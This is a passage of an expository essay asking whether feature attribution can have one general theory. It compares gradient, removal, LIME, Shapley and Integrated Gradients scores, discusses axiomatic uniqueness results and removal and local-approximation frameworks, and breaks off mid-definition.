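# Can There Be One General Theory of Feature Attribution?

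## What feature attribution is and what a general theory would have to do

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input a score meant to express how much it influenced the prediction. Developers use the scores to debug models, auditors would like to use them to check whether a model relies on sex or race, and scientists look to them for hints about which variables matter in nature. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, which often give different results for the same prediction. They may not yet have found the right definition of influence, or "influence" may cover several different quantities, so that the definition has to change with the data, the purpose or the model.

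There is no agreed definition of feature attribution. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and the 24 who had used feature attribution named 16 different techniques between them. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that some of this variety may reflect real differences between tasks, which bears on whether one general theory is possible.

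### Models, features and scores

A model can be written as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, whose entries are the features, and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability of a disease. A feature attribution for that prediction is a vector of scores $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, one per feature. Most methods also need a baseline, a reference input $x'$ to compare with $x$. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the baseline by arguing that people blame something for an outcome when they imagine the outcome without it, and that the baseline represents this absence.

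*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method about as generally as possible, as any function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of a model $f$, a distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs and an example $x$. This definition is so broad that it includes a rule that always gives every feature a score of zero. The hard part is to say which of these functions should count as measures of influence.

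In an image, the features are pixels. A hospital might have a model that estimates the probability of disease from an X-ray. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, someone wants to know whether the model relies on a watermark in the image.

In a text, the features are usually words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, and a user who saw only that figure would have trusted it. But the scores for one post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

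In a table, the features are the columns, such as a loan applicant's income, age and education. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a rejected applicant probably wants to hear about things they can change, such as not having a high school diploma, and not about their age.

### Five ways to compute a score

The simplest of the five methods here is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that linear function are the derivatives:

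$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ moves slightly from its present value. (For their heat maps, Simonyan and colleagues kept only the size of the derivative and dropped its sign.)

The other methods, in one way or another, compare the input with something further away. Three of them use a value function $v(S)$, which says what the model's output is when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Models rarely accept inputs with holes in them, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. The simplest choice is to give each absent feature its baseline value. With $N$ for the set of all features, single-feature removal is then

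$$a_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The score is the drop in the model's output when only feature $i$ is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists several methods of this form, including occlusion, which blanks out parts of an image.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, switches off many random groups of features, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to the results:

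$$\min_{a_0, \ldots, a_n} \; \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(a_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i - v(S)\Big)^2 + \Omega(a)$$

The score is the coefficient of feature $i$ in the fitted model. The weight $\pi(S)$ is larger for altered inputs that are close to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the number of non-zero scores small enough for a person to read them.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff or cost among players:

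$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The score is the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds its SHAP method on this formula. Its value function is the expected prediction given the values of the features in $S$, so absent features are treated as unknown rather than set to fixed values. The example below uses the simpler baseline version.

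Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If $z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ is the point reached at time $t$, and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, then

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(z(t)\big)\,dt$$

The score is feature $i$'s contribution to the total change along that line. Shapley scores with a baseline and Integrated Gradients scores both add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The other three methods do not guarantee it.

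### One function, several answers

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ equals 1 at the input $(1, 1)$. If $x_1$ is the mass of a car and $x_2$ is its speed, in units that make both equal to 1, then $f$ is twice the car's kinetic energy. Here are the scores for mass and speed under two baselines.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Single-feature removal | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
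| LIME, without the penalty | from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 0) |

The gradient does not depend on the baseline. The derivatives are $x_2^2 = 1$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2$. They are useful to a driver who wants to reduce the energy a little, because cutting the speed by 1% reduces it about twice as much as cutting the mass by 1%.

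Removal suits a different question, which is how much of the energy would be lost if the car had been standing still. All of it would be lost, as it would if the car had no mass, so each feature scores 1. The scores add up to 2 although the output is 1, which looks like an error to somebody who wants to divide the output between the features, but not to somebody who asked about standing still. A score of 1/2 would mislead the second person, because it suggests that half of the energy would remain.

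The Shapley value divides the output between the features. When the features are added one at a time from (0, 0), the first changes nothing and the second produces the whole output. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Integrated Gradients also divides the output, but it increases both features together. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the derivatives are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$, which integrate to 1/3 and 2/3. Speed gets the larger share because it is squared.

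LIME's scores fall between those of the Shapley value and removal, depending on its weights. If the original input has weight 1, an input with one feature switched off has weight $w$, and the input with both off has weight $w^2$, then each feature scores $1/(1+w)$. This score is 1/2 when all inputs have equal weight, and it approaches 1 as $w$ approaches 0.

If the baseline changes to (0, 1), something with no mass at the same speed, the question becomes why the car has this much energy when a very light object moving just as fast has almost none. Only the mass differs, and four of the five methods attribute the whole difference to it. Those methods give speed a zero because the comparison held it fixed, but the model still depends on speed, and the gradient for speed is still 2. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using this effect on purpose. In the loan case they would choose a baseline that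 matches the applicant in age, so that age drops out of the explanation. An auditor would be wrong to take that zero as proof that the model does not discriminate by age.

None of these numbers is a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the simpler function $x_1x_2$ as an example of disagreement without error. For that function, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give (1/2, 1/2) with a zero baseline, and the scores change only when the baseline changes. In the car example, the square makes the two methods give different scores even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement for the minimum of two numbers, where their own method, Integrated Gradients, gives all the credit to the smaller number and the Shapley approach splits it evenly. They called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

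### Three things "general" could mean

The most ambitious claim is that there is one correct score for every feature in every case. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, expressed an early hope in this direction, that common principles of interpretation "apply in many scenarios". A year later they proposed SHAP as "a unified measure of feature importance" and proved that only one set of scores of a certain form has three desirable properties. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, make the underlying assumption explicit. They argue that if a unique faithful attribution exists, some methods must be unfaithful to the model, because the methods conflict.

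The car example is already a problem for this claim. A defender can treat the baseline as part of the question, so that each combination of model, input and baseline has one correct score. This accounts for the difference between the table's two columns, but not for the differences within the first column. The defender still has to argue that only one of the rows in that column measures influence and that the others measure something else. There may be such an argument, but it has to rely on something other than the function itself.

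A more modest claim is that there is *one family of methods*, with a common form and a list of free choices. Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into such a form, with three choices to make. Sarpong and Commey count five choices, and conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". But a family can be too general to be useful. The function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ also covers nearly everything, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about the X-ray. A family is useful to the extent that it shows what each choice commits the user to, or rules some choices out.

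The remaining claim is that there can be *one procedure* for getting from a problem to a definition, even without a shared formula. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, set out six steps: find out what the people concerned need to know, turn that into a formal problem, design a method for it, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data where the right answer is known, and only then improve secondary qualities such as robustness. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, propose a similar procedure that first defines what it would mean for a feature *not* to matter, then works out which methods detect that. They explicitly do not seek a universally correct definition.

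A procedure can also be empty, since "decide what you want before you measure it" is good advice about anything. A procedure would amount to a theory if two competent people who followed it for the same problem arrived at the same definition. Haufe and colleagues concede that the weak point is translating an informal need into a formal problem. No proof can show that this translation is right, so they rely on consensus among people from the relevant professions.

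### What the definition might depend on

Everyone accepts that the *scores* change from one model or input to another, since $f$ and $x$ are in the formulas. People disagree about whether the *rule* that produces the scores also has to change, and four things might force it to.

A general theory would have to cover different domains, meaning the kinds of data that models take. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for pictures and a vector of zeros in place of the words for text. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, since an age of zero describes a newborn. According to Covert and colleagues, LIME uses different removal rules in different domains. It replaces patches of an image with a default such as grey, but replaces an entry in a table with a random draw from other values in that column. These rules could be seen as two implementations of a single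 definition or as two definitions that share a name.

Another is the end-task, the question a person wants to answer with the attribution. Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator who asks whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who asks whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer who wants to delete the features a model does not use. They argue that no single explanation can serve all three. All three could be working with tabular data, so dependence on the end-task is separate from dependence on the domain.

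The data-generating process, meaning the statistical and causal relations in the world that produced the data, might also matter. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. It is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output, and conditionally irrelevant if it carries no further information about the outcome once the other features are known. It is irrelevant to risk if the best achievable error is no worse without it, and causally irrelevant if intervening on it would not change the outcome. If a table records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model reads only the Celsius column, then Celsius is functionally relevant. It is also conditionally irrelevant, because the Fahrenheit column holds the same information, but inspecting $f$ alone would not reveal this.

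Some researchers include the data distribution in their definition of feature attribution. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) addresses the case where the user wants to understand a model on the data it receives in operation, and treats any attribution that relies on artificial inputs from outside that distribution as invalid. On this view, the Shapley calculation for the car is suspect because it uses the output for a massless object at full speed.

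Finally, the rule might depend on the model or the learning algorithm. Some formulas do not apply to every model. For example, gradient-based formulas do not suit decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also reports, from 93,510 comparisons, that models with matching predictions often receive different feature attributions when they come from different classes, such as trees and linear models. This is harmless to a developer debugging one model, because different models may well work differently, but it is a problem for a scientist who hoped to learn which features matter in the world, because the answer depends on the class of model used.

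In practice these four things tend to vary together. Loan tables are often paired with tree-based models and applicants who want to know what to change, while photographs are usually paired with neural networks and users who want to know which parts of the image the model used. If a study found that one method did better on the tables and another on the photographs, the domain, the task, the data or the model could equally be responsible.

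## Axioms meant to single out one method

The best attempt so far to justify one row of the car table over the others uses axioms. A theorist lists a few properties that any acceptable attribution should have, then proves that exactly one method has them all. Anyone who accepts the properties must then accept the method for any data, purpose or model.

The best-known result of this kind is for the Shapley value. Deng and colleagues regard this result as strong theoretical justification for the Shapley value's faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model does. Sarpong and Commey also value axioms because a proof that a method satisfies one holds on every benchmark, while a good test result might not hold on a different dataset.

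### Shapley's theorem

A cooperative game is a set of players $N$ with a value function $v$ that gives the payoff of every group of players, with zero for the empty group. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states Shapley's 1953 result on dividing $v(N)$ with four axioms:

- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- **Anonymity** (or symmetry): names don't matter, so players who contribute identically get equal shares.
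- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to $v(N)$. For feature attribution this becomes completeness.
- **Linearity:** a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. To prove this, take any group $T$ and its "unanimity game", which has value 1 if everyone in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ get zero by the dummy axiom. Those inside get equal shares by anonymity, and the shares add up to 1 by efficiency, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its shares too.

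The car example with a zero baseline is a unanimity game, so mass and speed each scored 1/2. Squaring the speed makes no difference because the game uses only the model's outputs at the four corners of a rectangle, where $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are equal.

Lundberg and Lee thought anonymity followed from their other conditions for SHAP, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. The model multiplies three features, all equal to 1, and an absent feature is almost certainly 0. If the features are added in one fixed order and each gets credit for the change it causes, the last gets all the credit. This rule meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Adding symmetry back to the conditions fixes the problem.

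### Many games for one model

A more serious problem is that a model is not a game. Researchers have to define one by choosing $v$, and the theorem applies equally to any $v$, so it does not determine which to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list several choices that researchers have made. Some retrain the model on every subset of the features. Others average its predictions over the examples that match the input on the features present, fill in the absent features from a baseline, or average over many baselines. Each choice yields a unique set of Shapley values, and the sets differ from one choice to another.

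The difference can be large. Suppose a model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data are split equally between the points $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the input to explain is a very rare point, $(5, 5)$. The average output is about 2.5, and the output at the rare point is 25. Now let $v$ be the average prediction over matching examples. Only the rare point has $x = 5$ or $y = 5$, so learning either feature raises the average to 25. The features are therefore interchangeable in this game, and each gets half of the 22.5 increase, so $x$ scores 11.25 even though the model ignores it.

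No axiom has failed here, because $x$ really does change $v$. But people who find the dummy axiom obvious are thinking of the model. An auditor who saw that score next to a protected attribute would conclude, wrongly, that the model used it. (Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity, for the model $y^2 + x$. It arises only because they leave out the unused column when they explain $y^2$ and $x$ separately. With both columns in, $y$ scores 11.25 and 2 for the parts and 13.25 for the whole.)

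They found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features. The baseline version gave the other seven features zero, but the matching-examples version gave them non-zero scores. With a tiny amount of noise in the data, no two patients shared a value, and the matching-examples version gave all ten features identical scores. The matching approach has a better defence when features are correlated, but that defence can't be derived from Shapley's axioms.

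As a remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi propose stating the axioms for the model $f$ and a baseline rather than for $v$. The dummy axiom then means what people thought it meant. But when features can vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms.

### From the Shapley value to Integrated Gradients

The car shows where the extra methods come from. Cut the mass into $k$ equal steps and the speed into $k$ equal steps, and treat each of the $2k$ steps as a player. Add the steps in random order, and credit mass with all the changes that its own steps produce. Any given mass step is equally likely to find $0, 1, \ldots, k$ of the speed steps already in place, so the score for mass is

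$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\left(\frac{j}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{2k+1}{6k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary Shapley score of 1/2. With two steps it is 5/12, and with ten it is 0.35. As $k$ grows it approaches 1/3, the Integrated Gradients score, because the random routes from baseline to input get closer to the straight line between them. Sundararajan and Najmi describe Integrated Gradients as the Shapley value of very many very small players. Economists already knew it as the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and others used to share costs when demand varies continuously.

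Every $k$ gives a rule that satisfies dummy, completeness, linearity and symmetry, so a uniqueness proof needs more axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi borrow three from the literature on cost sharing. *Affine scale invariance* means that a feature's units don't affect its score, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The ordinary Shapley value with a baseline and Integrated Gradients both satisfy this axiom, but they differ on the other two.

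*Demand monotonicity* requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's score never falls either. Integrated Gradients violates this for a model that outputs the minimum of two numbers, with a zero baseline. When the second number is 1, a first number of 0.9 gets a score of 0.9 because it is the smaller. If the first number rises to 1.1, its score drops to zero, even though the minimum rises from 0.9 to 1. Its Shapley score rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

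*Proportionality* requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the required ratio of five to one. The Shapley value gives 170 and 46, which violates the axiom.

Two people could therefore accept the same five axioms, differ on the sixth, and each have a uniqueness theorem. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems to me only partly right for these two methods, because a preference needs a reason. There is a reason for each axiom, but neither reason is about influence.

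### What the uniqueness proofs needed

The inventors of Integrated Gradients had their own uniqueness argument in 2017, which used symmetry in place of proportionality. It started from *path methods*, which follow some path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input and add up each feature's contribution on the way:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt$$

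All path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. (They also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that the scores depend only on the function the model computes.) The argument for a single method had two steps, both flawed. It claimed that only path methods satisfy these axioms, and that among path methods only the straight-line path treats symmetric features equally.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, challenged the claim about path methods. A simple example shows the kind of rule that the axioms still allow. For a model with two features, the rule starts with the Integrated Gradients scores, adds ten times the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ at the baseline to one feature's score, and subtracts the same amount from the other's. The total is unchanged, the rule is still linear, and a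 feature that the model ignores still gets zero. But for $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, the scores at $(1, 1)$ become 10.5 and −9.5, even though raising either feature between the baseline and $(1, 1)$ never lowers the output.

The missing axiom is *non-decreasing positivity*. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls on any route that moves every feature steadily from baseline to input. With this axiom added, the possible methods are exactly the averages over such routes. The Shapley value is one of them, an average over $n!$ routes that switch features one at a time.

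The symmetry step failed for a different reason, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021. Symmetry constrains a method only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) closes this gap with affine scale invariance. If every feature differs from its baseline, shifting and rescaling each feature can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones. All features then have equal values and equal baselines, so symmetry requires the straight line.

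They give four sound characterisations in all. Each contains at least one condition that the Shapley value fails.

| Distinctive condition | What it requires | How the Shapley value fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | The method follows one path, treats symmetric features equally and ignores units | It averages over many paths |
| Proportionality | Scores follow the features' values when only their sum matters | For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ it gives 170 and 46 |
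| Symmetric monotonicity | A feature with a slope at least as large everywhere gets a score per unit at least as large, even across models | In the same example the slopes are equal, but the scores per unit are 34 and 46 |
| Credit by powers | In a product of powers, credit follows the exponents, and other smooth functions follow by approximation | It splits $x_1^{100}x_2$ evenly, where Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 and 1/101 |

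Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate the single path by saying that it takes little computation, which makes a method practical but doesn't show that it is correct. Credit by powers comes close to assuming the answer. Proportionality, they admit, seems more natural for investors who pool their money than for the inputs of a model, and adding an age to an income makes little sense. But combined with affine scale invariance, it covers any function of a *weighted* sum, including logistic regression. There it requires each feature's share of the change in probability to match its share of the change in the weighted sum, which many users would accept.

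The proofs also leave out some cases where Integrated Gradients is undefined. For example, the method needs the partial derivatives along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, but for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the larger of two numbers, they don't exist anywhere on that line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't claim to have found the correct definition. They write that it is "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method", and note that no cost-sharing rule can satisfy every desirable property. In their opinion, the distinctive axioms indicate contexts where Integrated Gradients is preferable, and other contexts may favour other axioms. This position is sensible, but it gives up the most ambitious version of a general theory, because the axioms now describe a problem and someone still has to decide which problem they have.

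### How much the shared axioms settle

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) instead starts from three axioms that nearly everyone accepts: completeness with a fixed baseline, the dummy axiom (which the paper calls sensitivity) and linearity. It concludes that the three are too restrictive.

Their argument begins with a model that depends on a single feature, $f(x) = g(x_j)$. All other features get zero by the dummy axiom, so by completeness feature $j$ gets the whole difference, $g(x_j) - g(x'_j)$. Next they approximate an arbitrary smooth model near some point $x_0$ by a constant, a linear part and a remainder $R$. The constant contributes nothing. The linear part is a sum of one-feature models, so linearity settles its scores too:

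$$a(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + a(x, R)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature. With a zero baseline and $x_0 = x$, the main term is the existing method Gradient × Input.

To limit the remainder they add an assumption, that the scores of two models differ by at most $C$ times the largest gap between the models' outputs. If all features lie between 0 and 1, and $M$ is the model's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives), then

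$$\|a(x, R)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,n\,M$$

$M = 0$ for a linear model, and every method that satisfies the axioms gives the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau infer that all such methods resemble Gradient × Input and may share its known faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images regardless of what the model does.

The algebra is right, but I doubt that it supports such a strong reading. For the car, $M$ is about 3.2 and the constant $C$ for the Shapley value is 2, so the bound is about 6.5, which excludes very little when the scores add up to 1. Also, $x_0$ can be any point. The main term is $(1, 2)$ if $x_0$ is the input, but $(0, 0)$ if it is the zero baseline, which makes the "remainder" the entire attribution. The paper extends the result to networks built from ReLU units, which have sharp kinks, by smoothing the kinks slightly. But as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature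 at a kink grows without limit, and so does the bound.

The extra assumption also excludes Integrated Gradients. The function $\varepsilon \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, yet for the input $(1, 1)$ and a zero baseline it receives scores of $1/\varepsilon$ and $-1/\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the function vanishes and its scores explode. (A direct calculation still keeps Integrated Gradients close to the main term when curvature is small, because the gradient can't change much along the path.)

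With linearity, the one-feature step also shows, without any bound, that the three axioms fix the scores of every *additive* model, $g_1(x_1) + \cdots + g_n(x_n)$, however curved its parts. Complete, linear methods that respect the dummy axiom can therefore disagree only about interactions. If both the mass and the speed of the car double, the base-2 logarithm of its energy rises by 3, and all such methods give 1 to mass and 2 to speed. They disagree only when the model's output is the energy itself, because mass and speed interact there.

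Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that some natural ways of strengthening the axioms lead to contradictions:

- **Completeness without a baseline.** The scores would have to add up to $f(x)$. A model that always outputs 5 ignores every feature, so its scores are all zero, and they don't add up to 5.
- **A local dummy axiom.** A feature would get zero if changing it *near the input* made no difference. Take a model that outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, with a baseline below the threshold and an input far above it. Nothing matters locally, so all scores are zero, but completeness requires a total of 1.
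- **Symmetry at every input.** Two features with interchangeable roles would get equal scores even when their values differ. Suppose the model counts how many of two features are non-negative, and only the first one is. The model is additive, so the scores must be 1 and 0, and they cannot be equal.

The local case matters most, because it is reasonable to call features irrelevant when no small change to the input would affect the output, and completeness rules out this sense of irrelevance. But the paper's suggestion that any change to the axioms seems to undermine the system is too strong. Integrated Gradients satisfies the usual axioms as well as affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, so the longer list must be consistent.

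### Attribution as a weighted total of outputs

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by keeping only linearity. (Bilodeau and colleagues give separate grounds for caution about completeness and linearity in combination.) They add a continuity condition: if a sequence of models converges uniformly to $f$, their scores converge to the scores of $f$. A classical result, the Riesz–Markov theorem, then gives every such method for continuous models the same form:

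$$a_i(x, f) = \int_{[0,1]^n} f(y)\, d\mu_{i,x}(y)$$

The measure $\mu_{i,x}$ assigns positive or negative weights to possible inputs $y$. The score of feature $i$ is the weighted sum of the model's outputs on these inputs. Each method has exactly one such set of measures. For example, the method that removes a single feature puts weight $+1$ on the input $x$ and $-1$ on the same input with feature $i$ at its baseline.

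To show where a measure might come from, Taimeskhanov and Garreau build one for two features between 0 and 1. They start with a very simple model, which outputs 1 inside the rectangle $a < x_1 \le b$, $c < x_2 \le d$ and 0 outside it. They propose that $x_1$ should score $d - c$ if it lies between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. Likewise, $x_2$ should score $b - a$ if it lies between $c$ and $d$, and zero otherwise. Their reasoning is that if the interval from $c$ to $d$ is wide, nearly any $x_2$ falls inside it, so the output depends mostly on $x_1$.

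They then cover the square with a fine grid and approximate $f$ by a constant on each small rectangle. By linearity, the scores for the rectangles add up. Only the rectangles in the column that contains $x_1$ contribute to its score, each in proportion to its height. As the grid becomes finer, the sums turn into integrals:

$$a(x, f) = \left(\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy,\; \int_0^1 f(y, x_2)\,dy\right)$$

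Each score is the average output when one feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly. Statisticians have long used this quantity, called *partial dependence*. The framework is very general in that it also allows other measures, which yield averages over the data instead, and gives explicit formulas for ReLU networks and for decision trees, where gradients are useless.

For the car at $(1, 1)$, mass scores 1/3 and speed scores 1/2. These scores don't add up to 1, which is expected without completeness. The loss of the dummy axiom is harder to accept. If a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, then $x_2$ still scores 1/2, the model's average output. Subtracting that average from every score restores the dummy axiom, but the subtraction is itself a change of measure.

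The old axioms all translate into conditions on the measures. Completeness means that the measures of all the features add up to weight $+1$ on the input and $-1$ on the baseline. The dummy axiom means that, for any fixed values of the other features, the weights on the different values of feature $i$ sum to zero. The framework therefore keeps the axioms and provides a common space in which to impose them, although gradients and Integrated Gradients lie outside it because they fail the continuity condition.

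### A gap or a parameter?

The theorem does not determine the measure, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept this. In their framework, attributing a prediction means choosing a family of measures. *GRALIS* (2026) reaches a similar result with a related theorem for Hilbert spaces. It proves, without assuming completeness, that linear, continuous attributions have a unique representation, but only after someone has fixed the attribution mechanism, the space it works on and the measure.

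Free parameters are not a defect in themselves. The formula for distance, for example, leaves open which two towns to measure between. The measure would be an acceptable parameter of this kind if the user's question determined it, and sometimes it does. The question "How much energy would be lost if the car stood still?" compares two situations, so the measure puts $+1$ on one and $-1$ on the other. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant who wants a comparison with successful applicants of the same age has described where most of the weight should go.

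The question "How much of the energy is due to the speed?" is different because it doesn't determine a single answer. The rules that cut mass and speed into $k$ steps all have the required form for finite $k$, and all satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. They attribute between 1/2 and nearly 2/3 of the energy to speed, depending on $k$. Nothing in the question selects a value of $k$, so it leaves the measure unspecified. An extra axiom such as proportionality would specify the measure, but the user who asked the question has probably never considered whether to accept that axiom.

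The framework also allows measures that are no use for answering any question, such as one that scores every feature by the model's output on some unrelated input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau explore narrowing the choice by searching for measures that do well on a test. They use linear models with known weights and look at *recall*, the share of the heavily weighted features that receive a large score. For probability measures, high recall depends on the model's output being large in absolute value at the average input under the measure.

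Recall alone is too easy to satisfy, since a method that flags every feature achieves it perfectly. A companion result for *precision* also requires small scores for unimportant features. In both cases, even with the test fixed in advance, the best measure generally depends on the weights of the model being explained. The authors say that no single measure can, in general, be optimal for all models without restrictions on the models.

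## Common frameworks and the choices they leave open

A family of methods can be general even if no single member suits every model. Several groups have tried to describe such a family, each with its own idea of what the methods share. If they are right, people who argue about two methods are disagreeing about one or two settings, which is easier to discuss than a choice between unrelated algorithms.

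### Removing features

Covert and colleagues start from the observation that many methods measure influence by taking features away. They need three choices to specify any such method. The removal rule determines the model's output when only some features are present. The behaviour is the number that the user wants to explain, which may be the prediction itself or its error. The summary turns the results for all the subsets of features into one score per feature. (The value function $v(S)$ combines the removal rule and the behaviour.)

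The 26 methods in the framework use 14 removal rules, ranging from blurring part of an image to training a new model without the absent features. Covert and colleagues argue that two of these rules don't fully remove the feature. A mountain in a photograph can still be recognized after it is blurred. When LIME removes an entry from a table, it draws a replacement that differs from the original, so the result still depends on the original value.

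The choice of which behaviour to explain can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a feature in an X-ray raises the estimated probability of disease for a healthy patient. Its score is positive if the behaviour is the predicted probability, but negative if the behaviour is accuracy, because the feature made the prediction worse.

The choice of summary matters just as much. In the product of three features, again all equal to 1 with a zero baseline, removing one feature from the full set reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. Adding one feature to the empty set leaves the output at 0, so each scores 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The related Banzhaf value, which averages the change over all subsets with equal weight, gives each 1/4.

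Covert and colleagues show that LIME without its penalty can produce all four answers, depending only on how it weights the subsets. For example, equal weights give the Banzhaf value, and putting weight only on the full set and the sets that lack one feature gives single-feature removal. This is useful to know because the weights look like a technical setting, and someone who adjusts them to get a neater explanation also changes the quantity it estimates.

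The three choices are independent, so any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. Most combinations had no existing method, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods.

They don't regard all the settings as equally good, however. Their argument about removal treats the model's output $f(x)$ as an estimate of the probability of an outcome given all the features. The output for a subset should then be an estimate of the probability given only that subset, and the laws of probability leave just one possibility:

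$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $q$ is a distribution over inputs. If $q$ is the distribution of the real data, this is the matching-examples rule, which gave a score of 11.25 to a feature that the model does not use. That score makes sense as a measure of how informative the feature is about the prediction, but not of how the function uses it. The argument also does not determine $q$. Setting absent features to zero passes the same test, with a $q$ that puts all its weight on zero. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, which is reasonable for someone who has already decided to measure information rather than the function's behavior.

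### Fitting a simple function nearby

Gradients remove nothing, so they fall outside the removal framework. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring them in by treating attribution as *local function approximation*. The user picks a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions (linear ones, for all the existing methods), a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, which is a rule for generating altered versions of the input $x_0$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a simple function $g$ matches the model. The explanation is the best match:
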